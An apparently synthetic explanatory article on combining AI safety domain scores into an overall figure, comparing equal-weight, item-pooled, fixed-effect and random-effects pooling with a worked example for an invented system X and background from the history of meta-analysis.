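# Fixed-effect and random-effects pooling of AI safety scores across domains

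## Domain safety scores and the overall figures made from them

Fixed-effect pooling and random-effects pooling are two statistical methods for combining several estimates into one. Statisticians developed them for farm experiments and clinical trials, where many separate studies had each measured roughly the same thing with some error. People who evaluate AI systems have a similar problem when they test one system in several areas of safety, score each area, and then want or have to supply one overall figure. The same scores can yield overall figures many points apart, depending on the method.

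A *domain* is one kind of harm that an evaluator tests for, such as misinformation, self-harm or breaches of privacy. For each domain, the evaluator sends the system a set of requests, called *prompts*, and records each response. A *judge* then labels every response safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a keyword match, or a second language model. The *domain score* is the share of responses in one domain that the judge labels safe.

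If the judge is lenient, the score is too high, and adding prompts doesn't fix it. If the judge counts refusals as safe, a system that refuses every request scores 100% in every domain. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks (published test sets with their scoring rules), describes one benchmark, NESSiE, that guards against this with a joint score, which credits a system only if it withholds the forbidden information and also provides the authorised information on a matching task.

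Even with a perfect judge, a domain score is only an estimate, because nobody can test every prompt a user might send. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the prompts in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of prompts. The evaluator uses the score on the tested prompts to estimate the score on the whole population. The population score is called the *true score*, and in statistical terms it is the *estimand*, the quantity being estimated.

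The *standard error* expresses how far an estimate typically lands from its estimand through the luck of the draw. When each response is simply safe or unsafe, and the prompts are independent draws, the formula that Miller gives is short. Write $y_i$ for the score in domain $i$ and $n_i$ for the number of prompts:

$$SE_i = \sqrt{\frac{y_i(1-y_i)}{n_i}}$$

Suppose a system responds safely to 170 of 200 prompts on self-harm. The score is 85%, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 200}$, or about 2.5 percentage points. With 800 prompts and the same score, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, because quadrupling the number of prompts halves it.

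A 95% *confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, here from 80.1% to 89.9%. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh prompts and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside every score, and notes that most question-and-answer evaluations of language models have not included error bars.

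### System X

Take an invented AI system, X, and invented results for it in six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | Safe responses | Domain score | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 500 | 490 | 98% | 31.25% |
| Malicious use | 400 | 380 | 95% | 25% |
| Hate speech | 300 | 276 | 92% | 18.75% |
| Self-harm | 200 | 170 | 85% | 12.5% |
| Professional advice | 100 | 70 | 70% | 6.25% |
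| Privacy | 100 | 40 | 40% | 6.25% |
| Total | 1,600 | 1,426 | | 100% |

The domains differ in number of prompts as well as in score. The number of prompts can vary for reasons unrelated to safety. Perhaps someone already had a large collection of misinformation prompts, while privacy prompts were slow to write. In this data set, system X happens to do best in the domains with the most prompts, and that coincidence affects much of the analysis that follows.

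### Two simple summaries

The *equal-weight mean* is the plain average of the six domain scores:

$$\frac{98 + 95 + 92 + 85 + 70 + 40}{6} = 80.0\%$$

The *item-pooled rate* ignores the domains and divides all safe responses by all responses:

$$\frac{1426}{1600} = 89.1\%$$

Both figures are calculated correctly from the same table. The item-pooled rate is also an average of the domain scores, but it weights each domain by its number of prompts, so misinformation gets 31.25% of the weight and privacy gets 6.25%. In the equal-weight mean, each gets 16.7%. Moving weight from the domain where system X scores 40% to the domain where it scores 98% raises the overall figure.

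The two figures estimate different quantities. The equal-weight mean estimates the chance that system X responds safely when one of the six domains is picked at random, each with equal probability, and a prompt is then drawn at random from that domain's population. The item-pooled rate estimates the same chance when prompts come from the six domains in the test's proportions, with five misinformation prompts for every privacy prompt. If real users send prompts in roughly those proportions, 89.1% is a fair estimate of how often they would get a safe response. If the proportions only reflect how the evaluator happened to build the test, it is hard to say which users the 89.1% applies to.

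The item-pooled rate depends on how many prompts each domain contains. If the evaluator writes 900 more privacy prompts and system X again responds safely to 40% of them, the system and its domain scores stay the same, and the equal-weight mean is still 80.0%. But the item-pooled rate drops to 1,786 of 2,500, or 71.4%, moving from nine points above the equal-weight mean to almost nine points below it.

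The equal-weight mean also has a weakness, because it depends on how the evaluator divides the items into domains. If the evaluator merges professional advice and privacy, the combined domain has 110 safe responses out of 200, a score of 55%, and the plain average of the five resulting domains is 85.0%. The mean rises by five points even though the responses are the same, while the item-pooled rate does not change. An evaluator who reports an equal-weight mean should therefore give a reason for the choice of domain boundaries.

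Retraining can also make a system look safer on one summary and less safe on the other. Suppose it raises system X's safe responses on privacy from 40 to 60 but lowers those on misinformation from 490 to 465. The equal-weight mean rises from 80.0% to 82.5%, while the item-pooled rate falls from 89.1% to 88.8%. The fall in the item-pooled rate is smaller than the sampling error in a test of this size, but a leaderboard that ranks systems by their raw item-pooled rates would still put the retrained system lower.

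Either figure could be published as an "overall safety score". Solanke found similar ambiguity across the benchmarks in the catalogue. "Safety score" refers to a strict test of whether a system leaks information in one benchmark, an equal-weight score for personalised safety in another, and a weighted score for medical safety in a third. The composite scores in the catalogue variously use equal weighting, weighting by domain, weighting by inverse difficulty, and lexicographic rules, which rank the criteria and consider a lower one only when the higher ones tie. Solanke concedes that there is still no full count of labels reused with different definitions, so the evidence that the problem exists is stronger than the evidence of how common it is.

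### Where pooling comes from

Astronomers were the first to face the problem of combining measurements from different sources. By the 18th century they had many observations of the same quantity, made by different people with different instruments, but no agreed way to weigh them against one another. According to *Statistics as a Social Activity*, they solved this by recognising that all the observers were measuring a common object and that one model of error could reasonably serve for all of them. The tempting alternative was to keep the best set of observations and throw out the rest. George Airy, the British Astronomer Royal, put the methods for combining observations into a textbook in 1861.

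The statistician Karl Pearson knew that textbook, and O'Rourke (2006), in *A historical perspective on meta-analysis*, credits him with the first use of such methods on clinical studies. In 1904 Pearson compared soldiers who had volunteered for inoculation against typhoid with soldiers who had not. He calculated the correlation between inoculation and escaping the disease in each of five groups. The correlations ran from 0.021 to 0.445, and his overall figure, 0.226, was their arithmetic mean, the same calculation that gives 80.0% for system X. Pearson was uneasy about this average. He remarked on the "extreme irregularity" of the correlations, looked for reasons, and proposed an experiment in which doctors would inoculate every second volunteer. Shannon (2008), in *A statistical note on Karl Pearson's 1904 meta-analysis*, applied a modern test to the five groups, confirmed that they differed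 by far more than chance would explain, and declined to compute a pooled odds ratio for them.

This kind of variation was routine in agricultural research. A fertiliser that works in one county may do little in another, or in a dry year. In *The analysis of groups of experiments*, Yates and Cochran (1938) pointed out that the standard analysis of a single experiment may need changing when several are analysed together, because their errors are unequal and treatment effects differ between places and times. A year earlier, Cochran had formally modelled each observed result as the sum of a true effect, which could vary between experiments, and a sampling error.

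Gene Glass, an education researcher, coined "meta-analysis" in 1976 for the statistical analysis of results from many individual studies. DerSimonian and Laird (2015), in *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials Revisited*, counted 222 articles with the word in their titles over the following decade, nearly all in the social sciences, and more than 46,000 since 1986, a large proportion of them medical. They also describe an early case of a misleading overall figure. A review of 23 studies had concluded that coaching raises scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. When they reanalysed the same studies with Cochran's approach, they found that the large gains came mainly from studies with no comparison group of their own. In the matched and randomised studies, the gain was too small to be of practical use.

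Medical reviewers were using both simple summaries well into the 1980s. *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials* (DerSimonian and Laird, 1986) examined eight reviews of clinical trials and found that some had taken an unweighted average of the trials' results while others had pooled the raw data, often without first checking whether the trials agreed. One review covered six randomised trials of anticoagulant drugs after a heart attack. The unweighted average put the difference in death rates at 4.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4. Weighting each trial by its precision gave 2.9 points, with a standard error of 1.2, and only this weighted result has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. The weighted estimate was smaller because some of the larger trials showed smaller effects.

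This is why weighting by precision is attractive, and statisticians of the period broadly accepted it, but they disagreed about what to do when the true effects vary. Richard Peto, a British medical statistician, argued for estimating a fixed weighted average of the varying effects, as O'Rourke recounts, and rejected treating the variation as if it were random. DerSimonian and Laird sided with Cochran and gave medical researchers simple formulas for his approach.

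An evaluator who borrows these methods treats each domain as if it were a clinical trial. The analogy is imperfect because trials of one drug all estimate that drug's effect, whereas domains such as misinformation and privacy are chosen to cover separate subjects, and there is little reason to expect a system to do equally well on both. DerSimonian and Laird raised a similar concern about medicine, where a reviewer may use studies that are not really comparable to answer a single question.

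The fixed-effect model, in its usual form, assumes that all domains share one true score and that their measured scores differ only because of sampling error. It estimates the true score by giving more weight to the domains measured more precisely. The random-effects model assumes that each domain has its own true score, drawn from a wider population of domains, and estimates the mean score of that population. System X scored 98% on misinformation and 40% on privacy. This 58-point gap would be entirely sampling error under the fixed-effect model, but could be mostly real under the random-effects model.

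## How uncertain each domain score is

To weight domains by precision, an evaluator needs a number for the precision of each one. The usual number is the *sampling variance*, written $v_i$ for domain $i$, which is the square of the standard error. For independent prompts

$$v_i = \frac{y_i(1-y_i)}{n_i}$$

For system X, with scores in percentage points and variances therefore in squared percentage points, the formula gives:

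| Domain | Prompts | Domain score | Sampling variance $v_i$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 500 | 98% | 0.39 | 0.6 |
| Malicious use | 400 | 95% | 1.19 | 1.1 |
| Hate speech | 300 | 92% | 2.45 | 1.6 |
| Self-harm | 200 | 85% | 6.38 | 2.5 |
| Professional advice | 100 | 70% | 21.00 | 4.6 |
| Privacy | 100 | 40% | 24.00 | 4.9 |

The variance for privacy is 61 times the variance for misinformation. Misinformation has five times as many prompts, which explains a factor of five. Even with equal numbers of prompts, the variance for privacy would be about 12 times as large, because $y_i(1-y_i)$ is 0.24 at privacy's score of 40% and only 0.0196 at misinformation's 98%. The product is largest at 50% and falls to zero at both ends of the scale. When almost every response is safe, the score varies little from one sample of prompts to the next.

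Chance also affects the estimated variance, because the evaluator doesn't know the true score and has to put the observed score into the formula. Suppose a domain has a true score of 95% and is tested with 100 prompts, so the correct variance is 4.75. About one test in eight will produce 98 or more safe responses, and about one in eight will produce 92 or fewer. The formula gives a variance of 1.96 for a score of 98 and 7.36 for a score of 92. Weighting by precision would therefore give the higher score nearly four times as much weight as the lower one, although the two tests were equally precise.

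### Domains with no failures

Suppose an evaluator adds a seventh domain with 50 prompts, and system X responds safely to all of them. The formula gives $v_i = 0$, so the *inverse-variance weight*, $1/v_i$, is infinite, and the other six domains would have no effect on a weighted average. Yet a system that responds unsafely to 2% of prompts has a 36% chance of responding safely to all 50.

Medical reviewers face this problem whenever a side effect is rare. *Cardiovascular Events After Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy*, a meta-analysis of heart problems after a cancer treatment, warns that variance tends towards zero for proportions near 0 or 1, which may give some studies far too much weight.

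The quickest repair is to add half a count to both the safe and the unsafe responses. The new domain then has 50.5 safe responses out of 51, a score of 99.0% and a variance of 1.90. Its weight is no longer infinite, but the domain still looks more precise than hate speech, which has six times as many prompts. Adding half a count is also a convention, and the data can't be used to determine which constant is right. Adding a whole count to each side instead gives a variance of 3.63, which cuts the weight almost in half.

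The *Wilson interval* avoids the problem in another way. The simple 95% interval uses the standard error at the observed score, and at 100% that is zero. To get a Wilson interval, the evaluator instead goes through the candidate true scores $p$ and keeps each one that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed score:

$$|y_i - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_i}}$$

With $y_i = 1$ the condition reduces to $p \ge n_i/(n_i + 1.96^2)$. For 50 prompts the lower bound is 50/53.84, so the interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation, gives the same range to one decimal place.

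A Bayesian evaluator starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each true score is before the test. If the prior treats all scores from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the distribution after the test is a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + \text{safe}$ and $1 + \text{unsafe}$. For 50 safe responses out of 50, its mean is 98.1%, its variance is 3.56 squared percentage points, and its central 95% runs from 93.0% to just under 100%. This is convenient because pooling needs a variance, and a Wilson interval doesn't provide a single one.

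Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these intervals by simulation. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent draws approximately follow a normal distribution, which justifies the "1.96 standard errors" rule. Bowyer and colleagues drew true scores uniformly between 0 and 1, generated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated rate at every size. Clopper-Pearson intervals were safe but wider than necessary.

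A shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions is modest, but the simple interval performs worst near the ceiling, where safety scores tend to matter most. With 50 prompts, its upper end exceeds 100% for every score above 92.9% except a perfect score, where the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues also point out that a large total number of questions does not help if the benchmark consists of small parts. System X was tested on 1,600 prompts, but its privacy score is based on only 100 of them.

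In a Bayesian analysis, the prior can influence the result more than the data do. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, simulated two models on three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model B was truly better by 2.5 points on the smallest task and equal on the others. Resampling the test questions gave an interval for the average difference that included zero, while a Bayesian analysis correctly put B ahead. However, the priors already favoured B, centring on 50% for A and 52.5% for B, and on each task they counted for as much as about 4,000 answers. A uniform prior, which counts for only two extra responses, is easier to defend in a safety report.

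### Logits and the Freeman-Tukey scale

According to *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*, the conventional way to pool proportions is to transform each one so that its errors are closer to normally distributed, pool the transformed values, and convert the result back to a proportion.

The most common transformation is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

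A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 98% has a logit of 3.89, and the scale has no floor or ceiling. To find the variance of a logit, multiply the variance of the score by the square of the slope of the transformation. The slope at $p$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, so

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} \times \frac{1}{p^2(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{np(1-p)}$$

The same quantity is easier to compute by hand as 1/s + 1/u, where s is the number of safe responses and u is the number of unsafe responses.

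| Domain | Safe | Unsafe | Logit | Variance of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 490 | 10 | 3.89 | 0.102 |
| Malicious use | 380 | 20 | 2.94 | 0.053 |
| Hate speech | 276 | 24 | 2.44 | 0.045 |
| Self-harm | 170 | 30 | 1.73 | 0.039 |
| Professional advice | 70 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.048 |
| Privacy | 40 | 60 | −0.41 | 0.042 |

Misinformation is the most precise domain on the percentage scale but the least precise on the logit scale, even though the data are the same. The evaluator knows the misinformation score to within about a percentage point, but the logit depends on the ratio of safe to unsafe responses, which is quite uncertain with only 10 failures. The variances also differ less on the logit scale, where the largest is 2.6 times the smallest, compared with 61 times on the percentage scale. The choice of scale can therefore change a pooled result considerably.

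The logit scale works well for a single domain with some failures. Computing a 95% interval for misinformation on this scale and converting it back gives 96.3% to 98.9%, almost identical to the Wilson interval. Domains with no failures are still a problem, because a score of 100% has an infinite logit. Adding half a count to both the passes and the failures gives the seventh domain a logit variance of 2.02, about 20 times that of misinformation. The domain therefore gets little weight when the domains are pooled, whereas the same correction on the percentage scale made it look precise.

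The *Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation* tries to remove the link between score and variance. For $s$ safe responses out of $n$, the transformed value is

$$t = \frac{1}{2}\left[\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{s}{n+1}} + \arcsin\sqrt{\frac{s+1}{n+1}}\,\right]$$

and its variance is roughly $1/(4n+2)$ whatever the score. A domain with no failures then gets the same variance as any other domain of its size, and no one has to add half a count.

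Converting a pooled Freeman-Tukey double arcsine value back into a percentage can give misleading results, because the conversion requires a sample size and a pooled value has none of its own. Reviewers usually use the harmonic mean of the studies' sample sizes. *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman‐Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta‐analysis* (Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal, which had between 29 and more than 200,000 participants. The harmonic mean was 85, and the pooled prevalence was 0.00 infections per 1,000 people (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.00), lower than in any of the five studies. Three other methods that assumed a common prevalence gave between 1.94 and 1.96 per 1,000.

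If the true prevalence can vary between studies, using the arithmetic mean of the sample sizes instead raises the Freeman-Tukey result to 1.96, and using the geometric mean gives 1.59. Schwarzer and colleagues had no good reason to prefer either mean, and they advise special caution with the transformation. The logit also failed on the same data when the true prevalence could vary, because two small studies with one infection each pulled the pooled figure up to 4.27. Schwarzer and colleagues prefer to fit a model directly to the counts, which needs no transformed estimates or separate variances.

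The 0.00 came from an extreme mix of sample sizes. The conversion would be much less erratic for System X, whose domains have between 100 and 500 prompts. The risk is greater for an evaluator who combines a public benchmark of 50,000 prompts with 50 prompts written by a specialist.

### Related prompts

So far we have treated every prompt as an independent draw. Real test sets often contain groups of similar prompts, such as ten rewordings of one request. If system X refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so ten rewordings give less information than ten unrelated requests.

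In 2024 Miller recommended an existing remedy from the social sciences, the *clustered standard error*. The evaluator takes every pair of prompts from the same family and multiplies their deviations from the overall score. If family members tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive, and their sum increases the variance:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}$$

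Here $s_{i,c}$ is the result on prompt $i$ in family $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall score. The standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It rose from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in several languages, and hardly changed on RACE-H, another reading test.

Survey statisticians have a shorter formula for planning a test. If each family has $m$ prompts, the variance is multiplied by the *design effect*, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that lies between families. Suppose system X's 100 privacy prompts were ten requests in ten versions each, and $\rho$ were 0.3. The design effect would be 3.7, so the variance would rise from 24 to 88.8 and the standard error from 4.9 points to 9.4. The 100 prompts would give about the same precision as 27 independent ones.

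Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a score can vary when test problems share templates. Qiu gave a small mathematics model sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The simple 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, and with 10 templates it contained the target score only 51% of the time.

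Clustered methods work poorly when there are few families. Resampling whole templates, a close relative of Miller's correction, raised the success rate with 10 templates to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software repositories, resampling repositories succeeded 53% of the time for 40 tasks from two repositories and never for 40 tasks from one. Qiu got better results by estimating $\rho$ from a pilot or from earlier systems' results and widening the simple interval accordingly, which brought success rates back to between 93% and 98% on tests with few sources.

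The value of $\rho$ was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates but typically 0.034 for the coding repositories. These are not safety tests, so using either figure for privacy prompts would be a mistake. The evaluator has to record which prompts belong together and measure how similar the results are within each group.

### Repeated runs

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a safe response on one run and an unsafe one on the next. Many evaluators therefore run each prompt several times, but the total number of responses is usually the wrong value to use for $n_i$ in the formula.

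Miller explains why that is wrong. If the evaluator runs each of $n$ prompts $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between prompts} + \frac{\text{average variance within a prompt}}{K}\right)$$

Extra runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, going from one run to two cuts the variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the number of questions, $n$, stays the same.

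Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, quantify the mistake for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. They simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, and the average success rate was 48%. When they treated the tasks as the sampled unit, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points and the 95% interval was about 34% to 63%. When they treated the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks, the standard error was 2.5 points and the interval was about 43% to 53%. More runs of the same tasks would narrow the second interval further, but the evaluator would learn nothing about how agents perform on other tasks.

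This is a toy model, and the gap between the two standard errors depends on how much the tasks differ. If all 20 had the same chance of success, the standard errors would be about equal. An evaluator can use the run-by-run results to check how much the tasks differ, for example by fitting a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that gives each prompt its own baseline. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used one to account for repeated observations of the same prompts, in an analysis that included the safety benchmark SafetyBench.

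The problem of zero failures also arises for single prompts. If five runs out of five are safe, the observed rate for that prompt is 100%, and an evaluator who relies on it will predict 60 safe runs out of 60. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested such predictions on mathematics and science questions, where the aim was to succeed on all 60 attempts. With 10 runs per question, predictions based on the observed rates were off by 12 points on average. First estimating how success rates varied across all questions, then predicting from that estimate, reduced the error to 4.9 points.

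### The tested prompts or all similar prompts

All of this assumes that the evaluator cares about prompts outside the test, which is usually the case. Some evaluators only want to know how a system does on one fixed set, and the correct variance is then different. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the questions in the benchmark *benchmark accuracy* and the true score on all potential questions similar to them *generalized accuracy*.

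System X's privacy score shows how much the standard errors for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can differ. Suppose 40 of the 100 prompts always get a safe response and the other 60 never do. Rerunning the same prompts would give 40% every time, so the standard error for benchmark accuracy is zero. A fresh set of 100 prompts might contain 35 or 45 that always get a safe response, and the standard error for generalized accuracy is still 4.9 points. If instead every prompt has a 40% chance of a safe response, both standard errors are 4.9 points. The single-run formula $y_i(1-y_i)/n_i$ gives the correct variance for generalized accuracy in both cases, provided the prompts are independent. For benchmark accuracy, it can overstate the variance but not understate it.

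Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). NIST's summary compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond, where they gave similar estimates of accuracy but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula gave intervals that were much too wide. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid, but accounting for several runs per question made them narrower, and a mixed-effects model made them narrower again. The mixed-effects model's extra precision depends on additional assumptions, which an evaluator can partly check against the data.

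The choice of target can also change a comparison. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so an evaluator could correctly say that one did better on this test but have weak grounds for expecting it to do better on the next. Scores alone don't show where the variation comes from. Several models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables and one about whether arguments are valid, but more of the variation lay between questions on the table task, and the models were less consistent on repeated questions in the argument task.

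When pooling domain scores, the relevant target is normally generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy across the wider set of prompts that the test prompts represent. A privacy score of 40% on 100 prompts is of little interest if it applies only to those prompts.

### Judge error and the surrounding software

Even the correct sampling variance assumes that the judge labels every response correctly. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), automated evaluations often use a language model as the grader. Suppose such a judge labels every safe response correctly but mistakes one unsafe response in five for a safe one. If $p$ is the true share of safe responses, the reported share will be $p + 0.2(1-p)$. System X's reported scores of 98% on misinformation and 40% on privacy would then correspond to true scores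 of 97.5% and 25%.

The same judge therefore adds half a point to one score and 15 points to the other. The evaluator can correct the scores, but dividing by 0.8 raises the standard error for privacy from 4.9 to 6.1 points. If the error rate of one in five comes from hand-checking 50 unsafe responses, uncertainty about that rate raises the standard error further, to about 8.1 points. If one judge scores every domain, a mistake about its error rate shifts all the corrected scores in the same direction, but the standard pooling formulas treat the errors in different domains as independent.

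Judge error is probably large enough to matter. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, differences between annotators and sensitivity to prompt wording are often larger than the differences evaluators claim to detect between models.

An agent's score also depends on its *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks and rated how reliably the benchmarks rank systems, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. Unlimited similar tasks would have raised that second reliability by less than 0.1. A sampling variance estimated with one scaffold therefore applies to the system as tested, and can be far too small for a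 claim about the model alone.

By construction, System X has none of these complications. Its prompts are independent draws, the evaluator ran each prompt once, and the judge made no mistakes. The simple variances, which range from 0.39 for misinformation to 24.00 for privacy, are therefore the right ones for pooling.

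## Inverse-variance weights and the fixed-effect estimate

Suppose system X has the same true score, $\mu$, in every domain, and the six domain scores are independent, unbiased measurements of it. Any weighted average $\sum a_i y_i$ whose weights add up to one is then an unbiased estimate of $\mu$, so the evaluator can choose the weights only to make the estimate as precise as possible.

With independent errors, the variance of the weighted average is $\sum a_i^2 v_i$. Moving a small amount of weight $\delta$ from domain $j$ to domain $i$ changes this variance by about $2\delta(a_i v_i - a_j v_j)$. If $a_i v_i$ and $a_j v_j$ differ, moving weight to the domain with the smaller product lowers the variance. At the minimum, $a_i v_i$ must therefore be equal for all domains, so each weight is proportional to $1/v_i$. Lin, Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-effects model*, get the same result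 with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the weights sum to 1. They set the derivative of $\sum a_i^2 v_i - \lambda(\sum a_i - 1)$ to zero, which gives $2a_i v_i = \lambda$ for every $i$.

Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to one. The fixed-effect estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum y_i/v_i}{\sum 1/v_i}, \qquad SE(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum 1/v_i}}$$

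and the 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

Suppose two independent measurements of the same quantity have variances of 1 and 4. Their plain average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the first measurement alone. Inverse-variance weights of 80% and 20% reduce the variance to 0.8, so including the noisier measurement improves the estimate slightly.

### The result for system X

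| Domain | Domain score | $1/v_i$ | Share of weight | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 98% | 2.551 | 63.0% | 31.25% |
| Malicious use | 95% | 0.842 | 20.8% | 25% |
| Hate speech | 92% | 0.408 | 10.1% | 18.75% |
| Self-harm | 85% | 0.157 | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Professional advice | 70% | 0.048 | 1.2% | 6.25% |
| Privacy | 40% | 0.042 | 1.0% | 6.25% |
| Total | | 4.047 | 100% | 100% |

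The fixed-effect estimate, which is the weighted average, is 95.3%. Its standard error is $1/\sqrt{4.047}$, or 0.50 percentage points, and the interval is 94.4% to 96.3%. The equal-weight mean of the same scores is 15 points lower, at 80.0%, and much less precise, with a standard error of 1.24 points.

Both differences come from the formula for the weights. For a proportion, $1/v_i$ equals $n_i/(p_i(1-p_i))$, where $p_i$ is the domain score as a fraction. The numerator is the number of prompts, so large tests get more weight. The denominator shrinks towards either end of the scale, so extreme scores also get more weight. With equal numbers of prompts, a domain scoring 2% would get as much weight as one scoring 98%. Safety scores are mostly above 50%, though, and in that range a higher score means a higher weight.

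The second effect is large even without the first. If every domain had the same number of prompts and the same scores, misinformation would still get half the weight and privacy 4%. The fixed-effect estimate would be 91.9%, still 12 points above the equal-weight mean. An evaluator can't remove this tilt by balancing the test set. (A domain with no failures is the extreme case.)

### The common-effect assumption

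The derivation assumes that every domain has the same true score, which is called the *common-effect assumption*. This is false for system X. If its true score were 95.3% in every domain, we would expect about 5 unsafe responses to the 100 privacy prompts, but it gave 60. Its misinformation and privacy scores differ by 58 points, nearly 12 times the standard error of that difference. Of the six domains, only malicious use has a score inside the pooled interval.

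The fixed-effect estimate is also evidence that the domains do not share one true score. If they did, $p(1-p)$ would be the same for all of them and their variances would differ only because of their sizes. The best weights would then be proportional to the number of prompts, giving the item-pooled rate, 89.1%. Applying the fixed-effect method to logits and converting back gives 83.9%. These two figures and the original fixed-effect estimate should roughly agree if there is one true score.

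The assumption might hold for another system if it were so good or so bad that it scored almost the same in every domain. But evaluators usually divide a test into domains because they expect different results, and the requests, harms and training data behind each domain differ. Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018), in *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, think the assumption is justified for estimation only when the studies are near replicates of each other. An evaluator would get near replicates by splitting the 500 misinformation prompts at random into five batches, but not by testing misinformation and privacy.

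One repair keeps the weights and widens the interval. *Why the unrestricted weighted least squares should be routinely reported in medical meta-analyses* (2026) recommends multiplying the variance of the estimate by a constant that compares the scatter of the scores around it with the scatter expected from sampling error. For system X the constant is about 39.5, which raises the standard error from 0.50 to 3.1 points and widens the interval to 89.2% to 101.5%. That width is more realistic, although the upper end exceeds the maximum possible score of 100%. The estimate is still 95.3%, with 1% of the weight on privacy.

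### Fixed effects in the plural

A second reading of the same calculation drops the common-effect assumption. Each domain has its own true score $\theta_i$, and the model assumes no relationship between these scores. Statisticians call this the *fixed-effects* model, in the plural, and many now call the singular version "common-effect" to avoid confusion. Hedges and Vevea set out the plural reading in 1998. According to Rice and colleagues, it formalises Peto's earlier case for averaging effects that vary.

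On this reading, the weighted average of the scores estimates the same weighted average of the true scores:

$$\theta_F = \frac{\sum \theta_i/v_i}{\sum 1/v_i}$$

If the variances are known, the usual standard error is correct however much the true scores differ. Rice and colleagues therefore reject the common advice to check that studies agree before using fixed-effect weights. They think the analyst should ask whether $\theta_F$ answers a useful question. In a later talk with the same title, Rice, Lumley and Higgins (2025) use 18 studies of the proportion of patients who reported pain after a kidney biopsy. This example resembles a set of domain scores, and they admit that its heterogeneity is obvious.

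The plural model suits safety evaluation quite well in one respect, because evaluators choose their domains deliberately. Bonett (2009) explains that fixed-effects methods assume someone chose the studies deliberately, and that the conclusions apply only to the populations in those studies. An evaluator who only wants to describe these six domains doesn't need to assume that they came from a wider population of domains.

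Rice and colleagues interpret $\theta_F$ by writing each weight as the product of study $i$'s share of the combined population and the amount of statistical information that each of its observations contributes. For system X, misinformation gets 61 times the weight of privacy because it has five times as many prompts and each one contributes about 12 times as much information. So 95.3% is an estimate of how often system X would respond safely if 63% of the prompts it received were about misinformation and 1% were about privacy. I would be surprised if many deployments received that mix of prompts, so $\theta_F$ may not be worth estimating.

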